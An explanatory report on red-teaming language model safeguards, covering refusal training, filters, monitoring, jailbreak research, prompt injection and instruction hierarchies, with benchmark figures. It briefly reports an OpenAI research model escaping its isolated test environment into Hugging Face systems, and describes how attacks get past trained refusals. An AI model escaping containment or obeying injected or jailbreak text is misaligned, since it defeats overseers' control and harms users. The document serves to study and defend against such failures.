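# How language model safeguards are red-teamed, and the expertise it takes

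## Safeguards, jailbreaks and red teams

Red teaming a language model means attacking its safeguards with permission, to find failures before an unauthorized attacker does. Safeguards are the measures a company uses to stop a model such as ChatGPT or Claude from giving dangerous help, including training, filters, access rules and monitoring. Dangerous help ranges from writing hate mail to advising on weapons, and the risk of weapons advice has become harder to dismiss. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

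The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found weaknesses in every system the institute tested. It also found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, two models released six months apart differed 40-fold in the effort experts needed to break their safeguards. It is therefore usually more informative to ask how much effort it takes to break a safeguard than whether it can be broken.

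### What a language model does

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next, given the tokens so far. The software then picks one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. An answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred steps. Because the picking usually involves chance, the model can refuse a question on one occasion and answer it on the next, so a tester learns little from a single attempt.

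The context window is all the text the model can take into account when it writes its next word. In a chat product, this text begins with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company or developer and may set a tone or rule out a subject. The rest is the conversation so far, any documents or web pages the product has fetched, and as much of the reply as the model has already written. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, and has only markers in the text and its training to distinguish a developer's instruction from a sentence in a web page.

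A model trained only to continue internet text has no consistent tendency to refuse requests. Developers use refusal training to teach the model itself to turn down harmful ones. In a common version, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies and mark the more harmful one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model until its replies score well with the second model.

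A filter, also called a classifier, is a separate automated system that screens what goes into the model or comes out of it. It typically estimates how likely a text is to be harmful and blocks the text if the estimate is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets less harmful text through but blocks more harmless requests, which are called false positives. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, also counts as safeguards removing dangerous material from the data before training begins, later training, monitoring, access control and tests before release.

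A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. It may take one message or a long conversation, and may work for one question but fail for the next. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology. Developers have particular reason to fear universal jailbreaks, because anyone seriously trying to build a weapon has many questions to ask and would otherwise need a new jailbreak for each.

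Jailbreaks are easily confused with prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model's safeguards to get a harmful answer. In prompt injection, the model is misdirected by hostile text in a document, email or web page that it reads. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a page on which a stranger has planted an instruction to send the user's files elsewhere. The user has asked for nothing improper and is generally the victim. The defences differ too, since a filter that looks for dangerous requests may not flag an instruction to forward a file. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's models, accordingly has separate tests for jailbreaks and prompt injection.

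### One request, layer by layer

OpenAI described its own layers of protection in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. Four months earlier, one of its research models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists four kinds of protection in the document. Alignment, which includes refusal training, makes the model itself behave as its developer intends. Isolation limits the files, tools and networks the model can reach. Blocking safeguards check users' requests and the model's actions and stop the dangerous ones. Monitoring looks for abnormal behaviour so that someone can investigate and intervene. The layers follow the principle of defence in depth, so if one fails, another should prevent the harm, reduce it or raise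 an alarm. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, then shifts towards alignment, classifiers and after-the-fact investigation once the model is public.

Suppose, then, that a stranger with an ordinary account asks a public chatbot how to make a pathogen spread more easily.

The first safeguard checks the customer's account, using what the company knows about their identity, type of subscription and past conduct, without needing to read the question. The system can turn the person away or reserve riskier abilities for people the company has vetted. OpenAI does the latter with two programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the company counts both among its protections against attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has a heading for "trust-based access" in its chapter on safeguards. Account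 checks are useful because a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner can type the same sentence, and the text alone cannot distinguish them. However, the checks can fail when someone uses a false or stolen identity.

Next, an input filter examines the request, perhaps with some of the conversation before it. It can stop the request before the model starts to respond. But it has to judge the request without seeing the answer, and many questions are dangerous only if the model answers them well. OpenAI runs classifiers against cyberattacks and against help with biological weapons, and applies the same set-up when its own employees use an unreleased model.

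If the request passes, the model responds according to its training. It can use the whole context window, including what the user said ten messages ago, and it has more options than a filter: it can answer, decline, or give only the harmless part of an answer. But it has no information from outside that window unless the product supplies it, so it can't detect, for example, that a second account asked for the other half of the same recipe an hour before. Refusal training also has its own failures, which come from what the training rewards and how well it generalises to unfamiliar requests.

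While the model works, other systems can screen what it writes. Many current models produce a chain of thought, which is written reasoning that precedes the answer, and a monitor can read it. A model is easier to catch cheating if it writes down its intention to do so. OpenAI assesses how well this monitoring works for each model during training and again before release. An output filter reads the answer itself and can cut it off. It catches some of what the input filter could not, since an innocently worded question may still lead to a reply that is plainly a set of instructions. When the model acts as an agent, running programs or opening files, its actions need screening too. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors its models across most internal and external uses.

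Later review happens after a conversation ends, too late to stop an answer, but it can draw on weeks of use and compare many accounts. OpenAI combines AI agents with human reviewers to look for users engaged in cyber misuse, biological misuse or distillation (the unauthorised copying of a model), and for misbehaviour by the model itself. Looking across many requests matters because a careful person can divide a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. This kind of review conflicts with privacy, however, because some business customers use a model on the condition that its maker retains none of their conversations, which leaves the maker little to review. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, describes a system intended to address this. The system, in public testing since November, flags misuse spread across many requests while the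 conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

When review finds misuse, the company can suspend the account, search for related ones, inform the authorities and repair whatever safeguard failed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives case studies of operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps and surveillance systems for tracking dissidents. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. Case studies like these can only cover operations that somebody noticed, so they don't show what share went undetected.

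How much protection each extra layer adds depends on whether the layers fail on the same requests. If three layers each missed one harmful request in ten, one in a thousand would get through if the misses were unrelated, but one in ten would if the same wording fooled all three. Layers can also hide one another's faults. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards switched on before the model's release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that an early version, with the biological classifiers off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, while every version with the full production safeguards refused them all. Testing only the finished product would therefore have missed that one of its layers was nearly missing. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied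 an updated version that refused every request in the test even with the classifiers off.

### Red teaming and where it came from

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, defines red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. *STAR* (2024), a methodology paper, adopts this definition and adds that the process is adversarial because the tester intends to bring out behaviour the developer does not want. Ordinary users also come across failures, but without looking for them.

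A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of questions, written in advance and given to every model, with replies scored by a program or a person. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* says that benchmarks give quantitative measurements that others can easily repeat, whereas red teaming looks at a system from an adversary's point of view to understand how someone could compromise or misuse it. A benchmark is better for comparing two models or successive versions of one model, but an attacker isn't limited to its questions. A jailbreak that a red team discovers can be added to a benchmark, which will then show whether that jailbreak still works.

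Red teaming is older than language models. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces it to the 1960s, when the US military ran Cold War simulations to anticipate threats from the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists later used the name for teams that attack an organisation's systems at its request, work that overlaps with penetration testing. Chatbot makers had a reason to borrow the idea in 2016, when Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after hostile users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages. Researchers soon began paying people to provoke chatbots. One such project had collected about 5,000 conversations by the time two much larger studies appeared in 2022. One of those studies used human attackers, and the other used a language model as the attacker.

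In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to attack language models for Anthropic. They asked the workers to "make the AI behave badly" in open conversation, and collected 38,961 attacks. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful, which gave two chances per turn to catch a failure and produced training data. The workers did not know which of four kinds of model they were attacking: a plain one; one given examples of helpful and harmless conversation; one that drafted sixteen replies and used a scoring model to pick the two least harmful; and one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each kind came in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

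Only the models with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they got larger. The models with sixteen drafts resisted best at every size, though often by being evasive. Earlier tests with fixed questions had suggested that giving models good examples to follow was an effective safeguard, but when people tried to break these models, they did no significantly better than the plain ones. A benchmark and a red team can therefore give different results. The study is less informative about skilled attackers. Some 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know what expertise any of them had.

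Some months earlier, in work done mostly at DeepMind, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had used a language model as the attacker in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. A "red" model writes a question, the target model replies, and a classifier estimates whether the reply is offensive. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, a rate of 3.7%. The team then trained the red model to maximize the classifier's score, with a penalty for straying too far from its original way of writing. Under the weakest penalty, more than 40% of questions succeeded, but 78% of them contained the same word, because the red model kept repeating one approach that worked. A stronger penalty made the questions more varied but less successful.

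All these counts depend on the classifier, and Perez and colleagues warn that such classifiers are often inaccurate or biased, so real failures can go unrecorded. They offered the method as a complement to human testers. In one of their comparisons, 36% of the questions that paid human attackers had written for the earlier project were offensive in themselves, against 2.3% of those the red model wrote before any further training. People seem to have mostly tried to provoke the chatbot, while the model's blander questions exposed offensive replies that needed no provocation, so the two methods may find different failures.

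## Why trained refusals fail

Refusal training changes a model's probabilities so that, after a harmful request, the opening words of a refusal become far more likely than the opening words of an answer. It does not give the model a rule to check before it answers. Everything else in the context window also affects those probabilities, and a jailbreak is text that shifts them far enough for the model to answer.

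### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes for these failures, and researchers still cite them.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" calls one cause of failure competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims usually don't conflict, but when they do, the model may follow an instruction it was trained to refuse. Similarly, a shop clerk told to keep every customer happy and to give no refunds without a receipt may give a charming customer a refund because refusing feels like bad service. The clerk remembers the receipt rule but gives more weight to the other order at that moment.

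In a language model, the conflict is part of the training objective. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method GPT-4 built on, learned by maximizing a sum of roughly this form:

score from the preference model − β × distance from the original model + γ × skill at predicting ordinary text

The developer chooses the weights β and γ. The middle term is the same kind of penalty that Perez and colleagues used to stop their red model from repeating itself, and both it and the last term help keep the model fluent and versatile. Refusing harm counts only through the first term, which also rewards helpfulness. Training of this kind makes refusal likely but does not guarantee it.

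The other cause, mismatched generalisation, arises because a model's safety training uses a much smaller and more uniform set of examples than the enormous variety of text it first learns from. The model can therefore handle kinds of requests that its safety training didn't cover. It may understand a harmful request in an unfamiliar form and answer it competently, though it would have refused the same request in plain English.

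To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues designed attacks around each cause and tried them on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red teaming and 317 new ones that both models refused when asked directly. Half of the 32 were adapted from the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues had collected. For each of the 32 requests, at least one attack worked on each model. On the larger set, the best three attacks together succeeded on 96% of requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. They marked the replies by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if inaccurate, so the figures measure how often the models failed to refuse, not how often they gave useful help.

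Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanation only indirectly because they had no access to the models' parameters or training data. Two of the attacks lost most or all of their effect when the researchers changed the element they thought made each one work. They also found that fixing one weakness at a time has limits. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed. But Claude also refused a harmless request presented in the same way, and other attacks still worked.

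### Refusal in the first few words

A year later, Qi, Panda and colleagues found that refusal depended heavily on how a reply began (*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, 2024). They gave 330 harmful instructions to two small open-weight models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B. About 96% of Llama's replies and nearly 97% of Gemma's opened with one of a few stock phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I am unable".

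They then tested versions of these models that had no safety training. Llama gave harmful replies to 69% of the instructions and Gemma to 85%. When the researchers began each reply with a short apologetic refusal and let the model continue, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%. Even without safety training, models learn that text that opens with a refusal seldom goes on to give instructions. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect by making those opening words likely and changing little else.

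Qi and colleagues checked for this shortcut by comparing the trained and untrained models token by token on complete harmful answers. At each position they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Accordingly, when a reply was made to begin with harmful words, the chance that the model would continue harmfully rose quickly with the length of that opening, from near zero to more than half.

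The shortcut comes from how models are trained. Example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer, so they never show the model how to stop partway through one. Reinforcement learning doesn't teach this either, because it scores replies that the model itself produces. Once nearly all of those open with a refusal, the model is hardly ever penalised for what it would have written after a different opening. Qi and colleagues added training examples that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal, which often made the models meaningfully harder to break.

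### How training has changed

These experiments used models that are now several generations old, and developers have since changed their training. Under the older approach, models had to respond instantly and work out the safety policy from labelled examples without reading it. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that addresses both weaknesses.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It puts the relevant part of its written safety policy in the system prompt, and the model produces a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on these prompts, chains of thought and answers, so that it learns to recall the policy and reason from it without being shown it. Finally, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to reward good use of that reasoning,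 with scores from a second model that has access to the policy.

This should help with mismatched generalisation, because the model can use the abilities that let it understand an unusual request to judge whether answering is safe. It also lets the model make much of that decision before it starts its reply. OpenAI found that o1, an early model trained in this way, did better than GPT-4o both at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. Improvement on both is informative because a model can always improve on one by refusing more or refusing less. The UK AI Security Institute also credits this kind of training with part of the recent progress on biological misuse, but companies added filters and sped up their repairs in the same period, so the effect of training alone is hard to isolate.

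Other researchers have worked on making refusal training stay effective further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a method that trains a model in stages, and measured how strongly the model suppressed unsafe text at each position in a reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where older training has usually lost its effect, suppression was 2.7 times as strong as with a standard method.

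Training a model to reason about safety policy does not remove its earlier unsafe tendencies, at least in small models. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on safety reasoning written by larger ones. The models learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers, often after reasoning about the request. When the researchers sampled eight replies to each request, many of the requests that had produced an unsafe answer got a safe one more than half the time. The unsafe replies were also statistically closer to what the model would have written before its safety training. Picking the reply that had moved furthest from the original model cut successful attacks by 28 to 35% on average across three benchmarks, but somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's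 models are much larger and learn from their own reasoning, so the result may not fully apply to them.

### Are more capable models safer?

Wei and colleagues doubted that more capable models would refuse more reliably, even if reasoning helps a model to refuse. Competing objectives come from what training rewards, and making a model larger doesn't change that. A larger model also acquires new abilities that safety training may not cover. In their tests, simpler attacks worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4, but some attacks worked only on GPT-4, apparently because the weaker model couldn't understand them. The researchers argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

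In its trends report, the UK AI Security Institute compared models' capability with their robustness to attack and found an R² of 0.097, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.31. This means a straight-line relationship with capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

The data came from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with the institute in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to make AI agents break their stated policies, across 44 scenarios and 22 models. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded. The organisers then ran 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models. In its comparison, the institute measured robustness by the average success rate of such attacks, and capability by the score on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions.

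The correlation of 0.31 comes from about twenty models, so it is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. It also reflects more than refusals, because the competition mixed jailbreaks with prompt injection. Attacks placed in outside material succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 6% for direct attacks in the chat.

The institute concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort and money developers put into building, testing and deploying defences. Perhaps its best evidence is that its experts needed many times longer to break one model's safeguards for biological misuse than its safeguards for other harmful requests. The model was equally capable in both cases, but its developer had concentrated its defences on biology. Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the institute, recalls that people once expected smarter models to understand when someone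 was misusing them. Davies acknowledges in *State of Jailbreaks* that more capable models tend to be slightly more robust, but attributes the large gains to targeted work, such as separate classifiers and extra training.

Results from 2026 mostly agree. In a second competition, 464 participants attacked 13 models by prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA scores and attack success, almost exactly as strong as the earlier result. The p-value was 0.3, so a correlation at least this strong would appear about 30% of the time even if there were no relationship. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, attacks succeeded less often against the more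 capable models, with rates of 1.3%, 1.0% and 0.5%. Capability may help when the training is otherwise similar, though three models are few to judge by.

In July 2026, the safety nonprofit FAR.AI compared how well four leading models resist jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker using FAR.AI's tools could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000. It attributes the difference to more than a year of investment in layered defences, and notes that every weakness it found belongs to a class of attack for which a defence already exists. Four models are too few to show whether investment or capability explains the difference, but the differences between leading models are clearly very large.

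Studies also disagree on whether larger models are easier or harder to jailbreak. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects results showing each effect and others showing no difference, most of them based on two to five sizes of one model family. The paper also reanalyses data on small text classifiers that researchers had trained to withstand attacks. The computing power needed to push attack success below 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling a classifier's size multiplied the computing power needed by about 1.5. If chat models behaved similarly, defending a larger model would take less computing power per parameter, but the model would benefit only if its developers did defend it.

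Even if two models fail equally often, the failures of the more capable one are more useful to an attacker and therefore more dangerous. A jailbreak can make a model's answers less accurate, which gives some accidental protection. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) compared several Claude models and found that the more capable ones lost no more accuracy than the less capable ones under almost every jailbreak tested.

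### Why open-weight models are hardest to protect

Most of the layers described earlier run on the company's computers. When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, there is no account to check or suspend, the company's filters are absent, and nobody reviews the conversations. Only the safeguards inside the model's parameters remain, and the user can alter those. Shallow refusal is easy to get around, and it also takes little training to remove. Qi and colleagues found that a very small amount of further training raised the rate of harmful replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%, with the largest changes in the first few tokens.

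A company that hosts its own model can respond to a new jailbreak by adding a filter or retraining the model, but a developer cannot repair copies that others have already downloaded. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced an index of model safety on 1 December, accounts for these differences by testing proprietary models through their makers' services and running open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, as a determined attacker could.

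This matters because open models are not far behind closed ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind the frontier. On cyber tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute found that this model and another open one, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Strong safeguards on the leading closed models can therefore give governments and defenders some time to prepare, but perhaps less than a year.

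FAR.AI tested the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every direct harmful request, on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, so it would have scored perfectly on a benchmark of plain requests. The team then tried three kinds of attack that needed no expertise in machine learning, and these succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

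Someone had already published one of the three attacks on social media for use against the model's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on the new model, with a success rate of 100%. Either DeepSeek had not tried to fix the weakness between versions, or its fix had failed.

Struppek and colleagues ran all their attacks through DeepSeek's official service and never altered the model's parameters, so open weights alone cannot explain these failures. DeepSeek controls that service and could have protected it with filters. The poor result fits the view that robustness depends on a developer's effort. Open release makes the consequences last longer, because even a complete repair in a later version, such as the DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 covered in Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics*, would not fix copies of the earlier model.

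A developer who plans to release a model openly therefore has to do most of the safety work beforehand. One option is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model learns less that could cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute describes early evidence that this can work without damaging useful abilities, though it is unclear how precisely developers can target the removal. A 2026 commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point also calls for testing, before any open release, how well a model's refusals withstand attempts to remove them.

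## What testers need to know about context and model design

Whether a model refuses depends on everything in its context window, and the user's latest message may be a small part of that. Two testers can send the same sentence to the same model and get different results because the surrounding text differed. Much of the technical knowledge used in red teaming is therefore about how products assemble the text a model reads.

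### How a conversation becomes one sequence

Suppose a public library puts a chatbot on its website and instructs it to discuss only books and the library's services. A reader asks for a crime novel set in Venice. The model requests a catalogue search, the search returns six records, and the model recommends two. The reader then asks which team will win the football league.

The model keeps no memory of this exchange. For every reply, the software sends the model the whole history again, joined end to end: the library's instructions, the first question, the search request, the six records, the recommendation and the question about football. If the product had looked something up in the library's handbook, the passages it found would be included too. A program called a tokeniser turns this text into one long list of numbers, each standing for a token.

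OpenAI (2025) has published the format that its open-weight gpt-oss models use. Reserved tokens mark where each message starts and ends, and a short header gives the message's role. A system message holds basic settings, and a developer message holds what most people call the system prompt. User messages hold the person's questions, assistant messages hold the model's output, and tool messages hold the results of its searches. Some settings are plain text, so a developer who wants the model to reason for longer adds a line to the system message asking for it.

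The application assigns these roles, as OpenAI (2024) specified in an early account of how its models should behave. The library's software can therefore guarantee that the football question carries the user's label, but the model may still give that label the wrong weight, because it learned what the labels mean from examples.

A language model has no separation between commands and the other text it receives, since all it does is predict the next token. By contrast, when a program tries to open a file, the operating system checks whether the account may read it, and no choice of words changes the result. Programmers can also pass a user's text to a database in a way that stops the database from ever running it as a command, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Telephone networks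 once had the same weakness as language models, because exchanges took their commands over the line that carried callers' voices, and a whistle could imitate a command. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) recounts how a redesign in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel.

It would be hard to give a language model a separate channel for instructions, because the same words can be an instruction in one conversation and information in another. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email that is just information in one case, but in another implies a request to share project details that the system prompt protects. A library catalogue record might include the sentence "Read the first volume before this one." The model should pass that on to the reader and doesn't need to do anything else with it.

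Software around the model can still enforce some limits. It can check a required data format exactly, so it can block any next token that would break the format. No program can check exactly whether a sentence is about books, but the library can accept that risk, since the worst outcome is a conversation about something else, such as football. If the chatbot must never reveal who borrowed what, however, the library should not connect it to the borrowing records. David C recommends fixed limits of this kind outside the model, and repeats the rule that while a model handles text from a person, it should have no more privileges than that person.

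### The instruction hierarchy

Developers train models to rank the sources of their instructions. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this instruction hierarchy in 2024, with system messages above user messages and tool results at the bottom. OpenAI later added a level for developers between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting down from the top. Then:

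Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

A library might instruct a model to discuss only books and library services. If a reader asks for answers in French, the model should discuss books in French, which satisfies both the library and the reader. If the reader asks for a football forecast, the model should decline because the library's instruction excludes it. The model should still answer a question about the best history of football, since the reader is asking for a book.

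It is hard to get a model to follow the rule when someone is trying to make it fail. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks with a strict higher-level instruction, such as keeping a number secret or writing only valid code in a certain format. A second model, without safety training, wrote the conflicting lower-level message. It tested drafts on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised the ones that failed, within a fixed budget. A short program then scored several replies to the final draft, and reinforcement learning favoured those that followed the higher-level instruction. The team chose tasks that a program could score because a model acting as grader can be fooled, and training would then reward whatever fooled it.

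A model can do well on such tasks by refusing whenever it sees a word like "password". To prevent this, Guo and colleagues mixed in requests that looked forbidden but weren't, and counted refusals of these as failures. Training on the full mix raised average robustness from 84.1% to 94.1%, including on kinds of conflict that the training had not covered, but the model's win rate against an older model in general conversation fell from 71% to 66%. Without the requests that only looked forbidden, robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but the score for helpfulness on safety-related questions was 61% instead of 77%.

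Training of this kind may teach a model something other than how to distinguish roles. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained small open models on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the system message set a task and the user's message supplied the material for it. The models then resisted many more attacks. But when the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages, the output hardly changed, so the models had apparently learned which types of task to carry out, wherever the request appeared. More varied examples reduced that problem, but the researchers then found that the models mainly treated text near the very start of the input as privileged. In one test, accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% when some general advice preceded the main instruction.

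Wang and colleagues suspect that the markers between messages are too weak a signal, so during training the model learns to rely on whatever else separates the examples. Each token has a position number, and leaving a gap in the numbering between system and user text helped the model tell the two apart considerably more reliably.

### How well current models keep to the hierarchy

The best models now follow the hierarchy almost perfectly in some tests, while others often fail. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, and overall compliance ranged from 32.9% for Qwen 3 235B to 97.8% for GPT-5.4. On average, models followed a system instruction over a conflicting user request 84.6% of the time, but followed the user's task over conflicting text in a tool result only 69.6% of the time. A model could do well on the first kind of conflict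 but not the second; a version of Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% and 61.2%. All three researchers work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security.

The library's rule is among the easiest to keep. Instructions to stay on permitted topics were followed in 97.1% of tests, whereas a ban on using any tool was followed in only 53.2%. An operator can also make a chatbot noticeably more reliable by changing the wording of a rule, without changing the model. When the system prompt added that the rule stood even if someone asked to set it aside, average compliance on a matched set of conflicts rose from 78.3% to 93.2%.

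OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 99.99% on the company's own tests of whether users can override higher-priority instructions. It scored 99.79% on resisting hostile text in outside material, up from 96.23% for the previous model. However, OpenAI generated the attacks with the same automated approach that it uses in training, and a test that a model nearly always passes can no longer show where it is weak. Following the instruction hierarchy is also only part of refusing harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

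When a model breaks the hierarchy, the cause can be hard to identify, because a system prompt differs from a user's message in its position, role and wording. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated these factors by giving 14 open-weight models harmless conflicting instructions, such as to capitalise the same word in different ways, and varying only how each instruction was presented. All three factors affected which instruction the models followed, and the results differed between model families. The gpt-oss models mostly followed a developer's policy when choosing an action, while the Qwen models more often followed whichever instruction came later. In every configuration tested, when tasks involved choosing a tool or writing a file, models followed a policy less often if it was in the system or developer message than if the same words were in a labelled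 user message. At most 2.92% of replies mentioned the conflict or hedged, so a tester can seldom tell from the reply alone that the instructions conflicted. The models tested have at most 122 billion parameters, and the largest closed models may behave differently.

A few fixed levels may also be too coarse for agents, since a single message can contain instructions that deserve different priorities. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes tagging each instruction with a numerical rank. But the tags add more text that the model must interpret. Laddha and colleagues tried a similar scheme, and none of their models followed even two ranks 95% of the time.

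### Long conversations

In a conversation, a person can react to each reply, and the model's earlier answers become part of its input. The purpose of a request may emerge gradually over several messages, none of which reveals it alone. Safety training that consists mostly of short exchanges includes few such conversations.

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) of Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 closed models. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and also ran 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt. Depending on the model, success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% in conversation, and the models ranked differently in the two tests.

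| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

The figures support testing models both ways, but they don't show that conversation is always more dangerous, since all three of Amazon's Nova models did much better in conversation. The two tests also used different sets of attacks, so the number of turns doesn't fully explain the gap between their results. Cisco's team chose prompts partly because they tended to succeed, and the subjects included profanity and branded content as well as violence, so a rate of 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of requests for weapons would succeed. Conley and Chang took the verdict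 on each attack from Cisco's existing data and did not judge the replies again.

The attacks came from 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model, with an average of nearly five attacks in each. Attacks within one conversation are unlikely to be independent, so small differences between models mean little. The 45-point difference between the two settings of Grok is much too large to dismiss for that reason, but it comes from only one model.

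When a conversation grows too long for the context window, a product may drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, often written by a model. If the summary omits an early remark that revealed a harmful purpose, later safeguards that read only the current context will miss it. The omission can also hurt an honest user, such as a nurse whose explanation of why she needs to know about overdoses has been lost. Developers can reduce both errors by keeping the system prompt intact instead of summarizing it and by letting monitors read the original record. OpenAI also gives GPT-6 Astra what it calls safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations.

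### Tokens, languages and images

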